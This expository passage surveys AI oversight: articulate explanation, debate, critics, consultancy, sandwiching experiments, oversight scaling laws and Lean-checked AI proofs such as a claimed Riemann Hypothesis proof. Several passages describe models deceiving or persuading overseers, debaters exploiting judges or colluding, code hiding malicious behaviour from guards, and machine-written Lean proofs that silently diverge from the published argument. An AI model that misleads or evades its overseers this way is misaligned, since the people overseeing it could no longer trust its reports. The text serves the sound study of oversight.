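A simpler proposal is to make models write better. *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target*, an online essay about coding agents, says that they invent jargon, use several names for the same thing and write as though the reader had watched all their work. One agent, for instance, mentioned a "3-submission backtest budget", and its user had to ask what that meant. The essay suggests that training may cause this, because the model that grades an agent's work often sees the full record and can therefore understand a final message that isn't clear by itself. One commenter suggests showing the grader only a random fragment of the text, which would reward writing that a newcomer could follow.

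The essay defines *articulacy* as the ability to communicate precisely and readably, and distinguishes it from truthfulness. It aims for superhuman articulacy, partly because people could then oversee AI systems for longer before their own understanding became the limit. It proposes a public test that developers can train their models to do better on, and recommends that an independent body build it, because a developer's own test would invite accusations of bias.

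It also claims that articulate models would be easier to catch misleading people. Suppose an overseer finds 100 misleading reports, of which 90 are clumsy and 10 are deceptive. Each has a 10% chance of being deceptive, so she will reasonably blame the writing. If better training removes 80 of the clumsy ones, the chance rises to 50%, and each misleading report is worth investigating. This works only if she still finds the 10 deceptive ones. A model that writes better can also deceive better, and if she notices only 2 of the 10, the chance falls to about 17% and she misses 8 deceptive reports.

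### The same skill in the service of persuasion

To teach the administrator, a system needs a picture of her, and that picture could also help it talk her into a bad decision. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on user feedback learned to give harmful advice to the few users who would reward it. Kim and colleagues mention that a model's picture of its user can affect its behaviour in undesired ways. The articulacy essay lists superhuman persuasion as one reason not to pursue its own proposal.

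A comment on the essay objects that the cases that matter for safety are those where the truth is unwelcome. In those cases, a model can clearly explain either the truth or a welcome falsehood, and a test of clear writing would pass both. If anything, the test would favour the falsehood, because readers find it easier to accept.

The objection holds for tests of clarity and for any reward that depends on the reader's approval. It is much weaker against a test of what she can do afterwards. Suppose the administrator judges 20 recommendations, and a pharmacist knows that 10 are right and 10 are wrong. These are invented results for three occasions, each without the system.

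| | Right ones approved | Wrong ones approved | Total approvals | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | 7 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| After persuasion | 10 | 8 | 18 | 12 |
| After teaching | 9 | 2 | 11 | 17 |

Persuasion raises the administrator's approvals by half without improving her decisions. Teaching makes her approve slightly less often but decide correctly much more often, because she rejects more of the wrong recommendations. A developer would choose the persuasive system if rewarding approval and the teaching system if rewarding correct decisions. But a test with only right recommendations would favor persuasion, scoring the persuaded administrator at 10 out of 10 and the taught one at 9. The grandmasters' puzzles were such a test, since AlphaZero's move was always the correct answer.

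This test also has to cover mistakes that the system itself tends to make. A model could teach the administrator to catch dosing errors but not to notice that it recommends a drip for everything. The pharmacist should therefore use the system's real errors as the wrong recommendations in the test where he can, and keep these examples out of the model's training data. He should repeat the test after a few months, because she will forget some of what she learned if she seldom uses it.

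The test is only as reliable as the person who supplies the correct answers. For antibiotics, that can be a pharmacist. If the system has noticed a drug interaction that no pharmacist knows about, the hospital would need patient results to tell whether the administrator had learned something true. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) describes human learning as an understudied part of how people and AI systems work together. For overseers, the most important experiment would teach people with a system's explanations and then count how many of its real mistakes they caught.

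## Helping a less expert judge with AI critics and debaters

The administrator often has to decide about a patient before she has time for lessons. She may not need to understand the whole argument if another AI system can show her where to look. When she picked five steps at random from a 30-step argument, they included the faulty one about 17% of the time. A second model that had found the fault could show her only that step and explain why to doubt it. Confirming a flaw that someone points out is usually easier than finding it. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods like this, which aim to let people supervise systems more capable than they are.

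### One dose, three kinds of help

Suppose the system repeats its phenytoin mistake and recommends raising a patient's dose from 400 to 450 mg a day, on the assumption that the blood level rises in proportion to the dose. In fact, the level would more than double.

A *critic* is a model that reads the recommendation and names its flaws. It might write that the recommendation wrongly assumes the drug's level rises in proportion to the dose. The patient's record shows that when the dose went from 300 to 400 mg last spring, the level went from 6 to 16 mg per litre, while a proportional rise would have taken it only to 8. The administrator can look up the two lab results and do the arithmetic. She doesn't need to know why the body behaves this way, but she must be able to see that the results contradict the assumption. If the critic had written only that the drug's elimination is saturable, she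 would have had to trust the claim without being able to check it.

The critic may be mistaken too, and a *debate* gives the other side a chance to reply. In this method, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Here the system's defender might reply that the lab took the second sample just after a dose, when the level is briefly higher, and the opponent might answer that the nurse took it just before one. The dispute now depends on the time on a lab slip, which the administrator can read. She must also be able to tell that the time settles the matter. She can be fairly confident that it does if both debaters have agreed to that, but not if the defender can raise a new objection after losing this one.

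An *oversight assistant* answers her questions about the system's work. If she asks whether the patient's dose has changed before, it can give her the same two lab results. But she has to think of the question, and she has to notice when a reply doesn't answer it, such as "The level generally rises with the dose," which is true but doesn't help her. Researchers call the arrangement *consultancy* when the model that answers the judge's questions is also arguing for a particular answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors by human judges in consultancy occur because the consultant obscures the relevant evidence.

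### Scoring non-experts against experts

To measure whether a helper works, researchers need to know the right answers while the judges do not. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested a way to arrange this, called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts use the model to get the most reliable answers they can without expert help, and experts then score the results. A hospital could do this by having administrators judge old recommendations with an assistant's help and asking pharmacists to grade their decisions.

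Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), using known answers in place of the experts. People chatted with an early Anthropic assistant about exam questions in many subjects, or about a story of about 5,000 words that they had five minutes to consult.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
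| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The results come from only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth participant from each group who had done far better than the others without help and so was hardly a non-expert. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, which a real overseer wouldn't see.

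People with the model beat both people alone and the model alone, but this doesn't show that they could tell its good answers from its bad ones. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations about exam questions. Participants were most accurate when they didn't consult the model, and conversations that led to wrong answers were longer, averaging 5.6 turns against 4.5 for right answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered questions themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. Hard questions probably also lead to longer conversations, so the turn counts alone can't confirm this.

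By a rough calculation, this strategy could explain nearly all of the gain. Someone who knows 43% of the answers on a four-choice test and guesses the rest will score about 57%, as participants did alone. Suppose she instead copies the model on the questions she doesn't know, and it gets 57% of them right, its overall score when asked the questions directly. She then scores about 76%, almost exactly what participants scored with the model. The model was probably less accurate on the questions people found hard, so participants may have done somewhat more than copy. But an overseer who follows this strategy catches none of the model's mistakes on subjects she doesn't know. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern in the timed reading, where nobody knew the story in advance.

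### Judges who lack information

Many early debate experiments created the expertise gap by hiding a text from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges couldn't read the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in it. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 88% with a debate.

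Making the debaters more persuasive made language-model judges more accurate, but making consultants more persuasive made the judges less accurate. A consultant has no opponent to contradict it, whereas in the debates persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference. Human judges most often got a debate wrong because the debater with the right answer argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

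The two lab results fill a gap in the administrator's information in the same way, because she can judge them as soon as she sees them. A quotation helps much less if she can't tell what follows from it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters differed from the judges only in access to information, and that future systems may also reason better than their judges. They add that without verified quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

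Lack of time is a separate problem. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an online essay, argues that people could understand most of an AI system's actions given enough time, but don't have that much time for each one. A critic that leads the administrator to the lab results in one minute is useful even if she would have found them herself in an hour. By the same reasoning, hospitals should measure how much time a helper saves the overseer, as well as how many errors she catches.

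### Judges who lack skill

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested weaker models as judges on nine tasks. On some, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. On others, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, both had the same material but the debaters were more capable. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when there was a hidden article, but gave little or no advantage on the other tasks. On those tasks, GPT-3.5 improved slightly as a judge, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better without the debate.

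Consultancy is also a weak baseline, because the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. When the same model could choose which answer to defend, it picked the right one on 84% of the text questions without a hidden article, so a judge who always agreed with it would have scored 84%. But judges in this version believed the consultant as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When a debater chose its own side and faced an opponent, judges caught its wrong choices much more often, though they also rejected more of its right ones.

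Human judges may benefit more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers hid no text from the judges and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate significantly raised human judges' accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy stayed about the same with consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

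These percentages mean that 53 of 92 people answered correctly after the debate, which isn't clearly better than chance. The debate group also started below 50%, so even random second answers would have raised its score. The evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people reliable judges. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, judges who were at least 75% confident afterwards were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Accuracy was highest, at 65.3%, when groups voted after the debate and confident members' votes counted for more. Discussing the debate with one another didn't improve accuracy.

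The results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Some of these judges were already so accurate that they had little room to improve, and Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at classifying answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests a setup closer to the phenytoin critic. A weak judge sees a problem, a stronger model's answer and a critic's argument, and its verdict becomes the reward for the stronger model. Overall, the paper found that debate helps weak judges reward stronger models, but its judges were models, not people.

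Recchia and colleagues ran one of the most realistic tests with people, and the results were discouraging. They gave 106 freelancers questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each participant saw GPT-4's answer, knew that it was usually but not always right, and had about 20 minutes to research each question online. Half also received guidance from GPT-4 on what to look up to check its answer. Participants with guidance got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for those without. GPT-4 itself got 75% right, so participants would have done about as well by accepting every answer.

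Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. One explained that nothing they had found "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". For the wrong answers, experts thought that only 39% of the suggested lines of research would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A critic that writes "the level rose from 6 to 16" gives the administrator a specific fact that can contradict the system's answer. With only a suggestion to read about phenytoin, she has to find the contradiction herself, and she may take her failure to find one as confirmation.

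### Overseeing more capable systems

Helpers that work today may not work for a system that is much more capable than the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how oversight changes with this gap in capability. It treats oversight as a game between a *guard*, which tries to catch deception, and a *Houdini*, which tries to avoid being caught, and gives each model Elo ratings, as in chess. If the guard has a rating of G and the Houdini H, the guard wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). The guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal and about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind.

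The researchers rated each model separately as guard and as Houdini, and compared these ratings with its general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They modelled skill at the game as flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rising in a straight line, then flat again once extra ability no longer helps. In debates about commonly misunderstood facts, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On another set of questions, general ability made little difference to either side. When the task was to hide malicious behaviour in a program, greater ability helped the Houdini more than the guard.

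Engels and colleagues then calculated how often oversight would succeed through a chain of models, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose, to use invented ratings, that guarding is so much easier than deceiving that a guard has even odds against a Houdini 400 points more capable. Overseeing a system 400 points ahead in one step then succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 76% of the time, but both have to work, so the chain succeeds 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each step succeeds 85% of the time but the whole chain only 52%.

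With the ratings they measured, success at a gap of 400 points was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games, and it fell further for stronger systems. The debate figure is only slightly above chance, because the set-up follows Kenton and colleagues, whose judges chose between two answers and would have been right half the time by guessing. The researchers used no human judges and assumed that the debaters really oppose each other, whereas advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. The exact percentages depend heavily on these choices, but a person who relies on a chain of helpers does need every helper in it to be trustworthy.

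### Flaws that neither side can find

The theory of debate gives a reason to hope for more than these experiments show. Suppose an argument has 1,000 small steps, grouped under 10 claims that each rest on 10 smaller claims, which each rest on 10 steps. The opponent challenges one of the 10 claims, then one of its parts, then one step, and the judge checks only that step. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that a judge with limited computing power could supervise answers to far harder problems in this way. The judge needs only polynomial time, while the debaters may solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that such theories should put learning at their centre.

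The opponent has to know which claim to challenge. Suppose a dishonest debater defends the 450 mg dose with 100 claims about a simulation of the patient's body. One claim is false, but neither debater knows which. Even if the opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong, it may have only a 1% chance of picking the false claim. If it picks a true one, the judge checks that claim and approves the dose. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which the researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it arose in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can produce such an argument with little computation, but exposing it may take more computation than anyone has.

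*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different debate rules. One model, the *prover*, breaks its answer into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, only has to give each claim a probability of being true, without finding the false one. The prover then has to pick a claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If neither model can find a mistake in the probabilities, the estimator wins.

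In the phenytoin case, the estimator could rate each of the 100 claims at 99%. If the claims are independent and the argument needs all of them, the argument has a 37% chance of holding. The prover knows only that one claim in 100 is false, so 99% is a fair rating for each, and betting against it gains nothing on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can rate claims this way using computation comparable to the prover's.

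The rules also defeat some honest provers. An argument that really needs 100 true claims looks just as doubtful when the estimator rates each at 99%. An honest prover therefore needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. Suppose five independent checks support a dose and any three would be enough. If each check is 90% likely to be sound, the conclusion is 99% likely to hold, and at 85% each it is still 97% likely. Some correct answers may have no stable argument that the prover can find, and the protocol rejects those. Such rejections are acceptable for a drug dose, where the question then goes to a pharmacist, but they are a bigger problem in mathematics, where one long chain of necessary steps is normal.

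The guarantee depends on several other assumptions. Right answers, whether yes or no, must have proofs that a procedure could check step by step with the help of human judgement. People must judge the small questions correctly, and training must bring both models close to their best strategies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the main theorem because an earlier version defined stability wrongly.

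### Relying on the helper

An overseer who uses a critic, a debate or an assistant relies on the helper's explanations as well as the system's. Like the system, the helper can leave out a condition, invent a lab result or persuade her of something false. Training the helper doesn't remove the problem, because its reward usually depends on a judge's verdict. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 experiments on training models through debate. In one, the debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, models trained through debate exploited flawed rewards less than models trained with a standard method.

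A less expert judge can still benefit from a critic whose objections she can't evaluate, as long as somebody else can. Suppose the system makes 1,000 medication recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and the critic objects to 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. A pharmacist who checks the resulting 140 objections would find 45 errors, compared with about 7 in 140 recommendations chosen at random.

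The critic does much worse if it shares the system's misconceptions, which is likely when both are copies of the same model. If half of the errors come from shared misconceptions, and the critic objects to these no more often than to correct recommendations, it catches only 25 of the 50. The administrator would approve the other 25 with more confidence, because a second system had found nothing wrong with them. The pharmacist should therefore also check a random sample of the recommendations the critic did not object to.

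## Machine-checked proofs that no person has read

A critic can miss an error because it shares the system's misconceptions. A proof assistant doesn't have this weakness, because it checks each step against fixed rules instead of judging whether the argument sounds plausible. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls this rule-based checking an older style of computation than the fuzzy, statistical kind in AI models. The proof assistant Lean began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool to verify software, and mathematicians later adopted it. It can check arguments far longer than anyone could read, so AI systems can now establish theorems whose proofs nobody has read. Anyone relying on such a theorem needs to know what the check covers.

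### How Lean checks a proof

For example, to prove in Lean that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, an author first writes the claim in Lean's language, roughly "for every real number x, if x ≥ −1, then x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0". This is the *formal statement*. The proof could have three steps. First, the polynomial equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). Second, (x − 1)² is never negative because it is a square, and x + 1 is not negative when x ≥ −1. Third, the product of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative.

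Lean turns each step into an expression built from basic rules of logic and earlier theorems. A small part of the program, the *kernel*, then checks that the expressions fit together. The theorem about products, for example, needs proofs that (x − 1)² and x + 1 are not negative. If either proof is missing or is about a different number, the kernel rejects the whole proof. It would also reject a proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and this product is −1.

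Authors rarely write the basic expressions themselves. They write short commands, such as one that tells Lean to do the algebra, and other parts of Lean produce the expressions. Those parts may have bugs, and an AI model may have found the right commands by trial and error. Neither matters much, because the kernel checks the resulting expressions, so people don't have to trust Claude to trust a proof it wrote.

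The kernel accepts a few claims, called *axioms*, without proof. Lean's three standard axioms roughly allow a proof to treat statements that imply each other as equal, to treat equivalent objects as one object, and to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. Authors can add others, so someone could declare the Riemann Hypothesis an axiom and then prove it in one line. But Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so a reader would see the addition there. The list also shows any use of "sorry", the keyword that lets an author leave a step unproved.

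### Why people must read the statement

The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches what people meant. Suppose the hospital's system proves in Lean that, if 1 in 1,000 of the people screened has the disease and the test has the stated error rates, fewer than 2% of positive results come from people who are ill. The administrator no longer has to redo the tally, but she still has to check the theorem's assumptions. The letter also goes to referred patients, who have the disease much more often, so the theorem, though true, doesn't apply to them.

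A statement's meaning also depends on its underlying definitions. Lean requires every function to return a value for every input, so its libraries assign arbitrary values where a function would otherwise be undefined. In Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, dividing by zero gives zero. Another Mathlib operation finds the smallest number in a set of natural numbers and returns 0 if the set is empty. Someone who doesn't know this could read a theorem about "the smallest such number" as evidence that such a number exists.

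Worse, some definitions are only placeholders. In *MENTA v6*, González (2025) announced on a Lean forum a formal proof, verified without "sorry", that a certain condition is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. Within minutes, a reader pointed to a line whose comment labelled it a stub of the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. A theorem about a placeholder establishes nothing about the real function, even if the kernel has checked the proof.

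Getting definitions right can also take longer than proving things about them. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, described a project that took under ten lines to reduce a theorem to a statement about undergraduate-level objects. Volunteers formalised the eight-page proof of that statement in six months, but formalising the reduction took them more than a year. Buzzard (2025) added that he has always resisted trusting AI to formalise definitions.

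In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have turned 26 mathematics books into a library of 45,000 verified Lean declarations. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes the objections that Lean users soon raised. One user examined a book for which Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements, and couldn't find a single statement without a fatal error. These objections are forum comments on particular books, not an audit of the whole library. But Meta had relied mainly on other AI models to check that the Lean statements matched the books, and those models evidently missed errors.

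### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note and a set of Lean files that he said proved it, but he gave no readable proof.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. In a footnote, he warned that his account of Claude's part came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". He said the Lean code should settle any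 doubt. So although Alpöge was an expert and had directed the work, he had an expertise gap and relied on Lean to make up for it.

The newspaper expected the checks to take weeks, but they took about a day. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. The volunteers had checked four things.

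They started with the statement. Mathlib already had one, which people wrote well before this proof existed, so nobody could have tailored it to suit Claude's proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it. It says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes s = 1 because the function has no value there and Lean has to assign an arbitrary one.

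Dozens of people also compiled the code without errors and obtained the same raw proof file. The volunteers then put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two independent programs to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the same claim.

The volunteers still had to check the proof itself. Lean has had bugs, so several programmers have written their own versions of the kernel in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. The official kernel and several of these independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. The volunteers also ran the checkers on an export that records the proof but contains no code to run, because Lean files can run programs and a malicious one might tamper with the check.

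Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the tests. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, the log shows that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The theorems include a generalised version of the hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes the zeta function. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) ("The Riemann Hypothesis"), a Russian report, adds that on 22 November the official kernel was still re-checking the complete export, and the independent checks completed by then had found no errors.

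This is very strong evidence that the theorem is true. The theorem could be false only if Mathlib's definition were wrong in a way that many specialists had missed, several separately written checkers had accepted the same false proof, or the foundations the checkers share were inconsistent.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had released a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on a similar scale, with about 13 million lines, most of them machine-written. But mathematicians had accepted a human proof of that theorem since the 1990s, so Lean confirmed what they already believed. The volunteers who certified the Riemann proof had no accepted human proof to compare it with.

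The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, had told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no person yet fully understood the proof.

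People have begun to write about how the proof works. *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, describes a guide that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo wrote with help from AI systems. The second version, dated 22 November, has 265 pages, and a central step depends on 13 hypotheses that the guide doesn't prove. The Lean proof has no such gaps, so the guide's argument is less certain than the theorem it explains.

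People can read a second claimed proof of the generalised hypothesis, but it has not been machine-checked. Around the same time, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. Vakil said that it was written without AI and that the mathematician Brian Conrad had spent months examining it. Many specialists are reserving judgment because an earlier attempt by Masullo failed. Lean users have begun to discuss how to formalise the manuscript so that it can be machine-checked too.

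### How long it would take to read

Alpöge's proof has about 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 48,000 hours to read it, or about 24 years at 2,000 hours a year.

Ten seconds per line is probably too little for difficult lines and too much for repetitive ones. About a fifth of the lines in Anthropic's Fermat proof are generated boilerplate. If the Riemann proof has the same share and a reader skips those lines, the reading time falls to about 19 and a half years. A hundred readers splitting all 17.4 million lines could finish in three months, but each would have read 1% of the argument, and somebody would have to work out how the parts fit together.

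The length of this proof is a poor guide to the length of the shortest one. In October 2026, OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker relative of the hypothesis, and a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that he had condensed the argument to half a page, though he had to understand it to do so. Alpöge's figure of more than 250,000 pages for a written version is not a usable estimate, because he later apologised for it as a joke.

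Reading the statement is much more manageable. If the statement and the definitions it depends on come to 500 lines (an invented figure), a specialist spending ten minutes on each line would need about 83 hours, or two working weeks. Other mathematicians also use many of the definitions constantly and would probably notice if one were wrong. So people can carefully read the statement and definitions, since the kernel can't check whether they are right, and leave the proof to the kernel.

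### A proof that outsiders cannot check

OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory came with far less evidence. The theory underlies physicists' account of the universe, and another of the Clay Institute's prize problems asks whether it can be defined rigorously and has a property called a mass gap. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its model had proved that the theory "exists", but the reported claim doesn't mention the mass gap.

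The company released the model's output for two other results it announced that day but withheld the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof. A "shepherding committee" of five physicists will decide what to do with the proof, and has said its members "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before they release it.

At an hour a page, a specialist could read 1,147 pages in about seven months, so the proof is short enough for a person to read, unlike the Riemann files. The committee may well find a mistake that would have embarrassed OpenAI, which withdrew three other manuscripts that month within a day of publishing them. But until the committee finishes, outsiders can't read the argument or run it through a checker, so they have to take the company's word for it. The Riemann proof requires much less trust, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

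### When the paper and the checked proof differ

A company can also publish a readable paper and a Lean proof of the same theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that Lean may not have checked the paper, although readers will naturally assume it has.

They gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, the polynomial claim from earlier with a faulty proof. The proof relies on two false statements, that x³ − x² − x + 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are non-negative when x ≥ −1. The second is false because x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. They asked the model to turn this argument into a Lean proof that compiles. It found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof.

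The theorem is now verified, but the faulty proof is still wrong. A student who saw the two side by side, with a note that Lean had accepted the result, might learn the wrong factorisation and conclude that the polynomial is −1 at x = 0. When the researchers supplied a correct proof of a different theorem, the model returned a shorter argument that skipped one of the steps. The shorter argument was also valid, but it was the only one Lean had checked.

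This happens because models usually write a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, then revise it until Lean accepts it. No step checks whether the reasoning stayed the same. If the written proof is wrong, a faithful translation can never pass, so the process pushes the model towards a different proof. Kim and Lee's translator was similarly free to replace the solver's argument.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. It published a paper and, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes, a full version in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two.

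One lemma in the paper concerns a function F on a surface that repeats in two directions. It bounds how rough a second function can be, the one whose rate of change along a fixed direction is F. The paper's bound on the second function's first m derivatives uses the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem needs the first m + 5.

The difference comes from how the two proofs add up the waves of different frequencies that make up F. Undoing the rate of change can enlarge a wave of frequency k by a factor of about k, while each extra derivative that the proof controls tightens the bound on the wave's size by a factor of k. The paper controls four extra derivatives and loses one, which leaves a bound of about 1/k³ for each wave. These bounds have a finite sum over a two-dimensional grid because any power above 2 is enough. The Lean proof relies on a general theorem that uses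 1/k⁴, so it needs one more derivative.

The Lean estimate is weaker because it requires more of F. For example, if F is a tiny, rapid ripple in which each derivative is 1,000 times as large as the one before, and its fourth derivative has size 1, then its fifth has size 1,000. With m = 0, the bound in Lean is therefore looser by a factor of about 1,000, apart from constants. The paper's version of the step looks sound on the reasoning above, but Lean has not checked it. If a later step in the paper needs exactly four derivatives, Lean hasn't checked that step in that form either.

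A larger mismatch concerns the bound on the effect of pressure near the edge of a region. The paper's bound uses one measure of the flow, while the Lean bound also depends on a measure of how quickly the flow changes from place to place and is proved by a different method. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every moment rather than almost every moment. Bastounis and colleagues say that neither bound can easily replace the other.

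These findings don't cast doubt on the theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. They argue that the paper needs the same peer review as any other proof, because its lemmas and arguments could contain errors that the Lean code doesn't share. Readers can rely on Lean if they want to know whether the equations can break down, but not if they want to reuse the paper's lemma in other work.

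Hindustan Times considers the problem unlikely to be fatal, and reports that Hansen believes the Lean code accurately reflects a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That explanation is plausible, but if it is right, checking one proof did not check the other. OpenAI calls the Lean files "formalizations of the results presented in" the paper, which is accurate if "results" means only the final theorems, but many readers would take it to include the lemmas.

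### What the impossibility result covers

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can always translate mathematics faithfully. In their example, a textbook author takes an equation that contains n and several other unknowns. The author defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, no such smallest n exists, so r is undefined and a faithful translation is impossible.

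The equation x + y = n has this problem, because x = n and y = 0 always solves it. The researchers still wrote a Lean version that compiles. It uses the operation that returns 0 for an empty set, so n becomes 0 and r becomes 1. Lean therefore accepts an identity about a number that the author never defined.

Their theorem concerns equations with at least nine unknowns besides n. No program can decide, for every such equation, whether there is an n for which it has no solution. This holds even for a program that could solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. Equations of this kind can imitate computer programs, so that the equation has a solution for n exactly when the program stops on input n. The question is then whether the program runs forever on some input. A program that could solve the halting problem could test the inputs one by one and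 would eventually find such an input if there were one, but if there were none, the testing would never end. The researchers make the question harder without limit by adding further layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition, and on this basis they call faithful translation harder than any computational problem.

That description is accurate only for a translator that must, for every definition in an infinite family, either translate it faithfully or correctly report that no faithful translation exists. Mathematicians rarely write definitions like these. The theorem doesn't prevent a program from translating ordinary papers faithfully and answering "I don't know" when it can't tell whether a definition makes sense. The same limit applies to any step-by-step method a person might follow, so it isn't specific to AI.

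The mistranslation in their example could also be prevented by requiring the translator to use Mathlib's other way of defining the smallest number with a property, which requires a proof that such a number exists. The version with x + y = n would then not compile. The translator would sometimes reject a good definition because it couldn't find the proof, but it would not accept one that no number satisfies.

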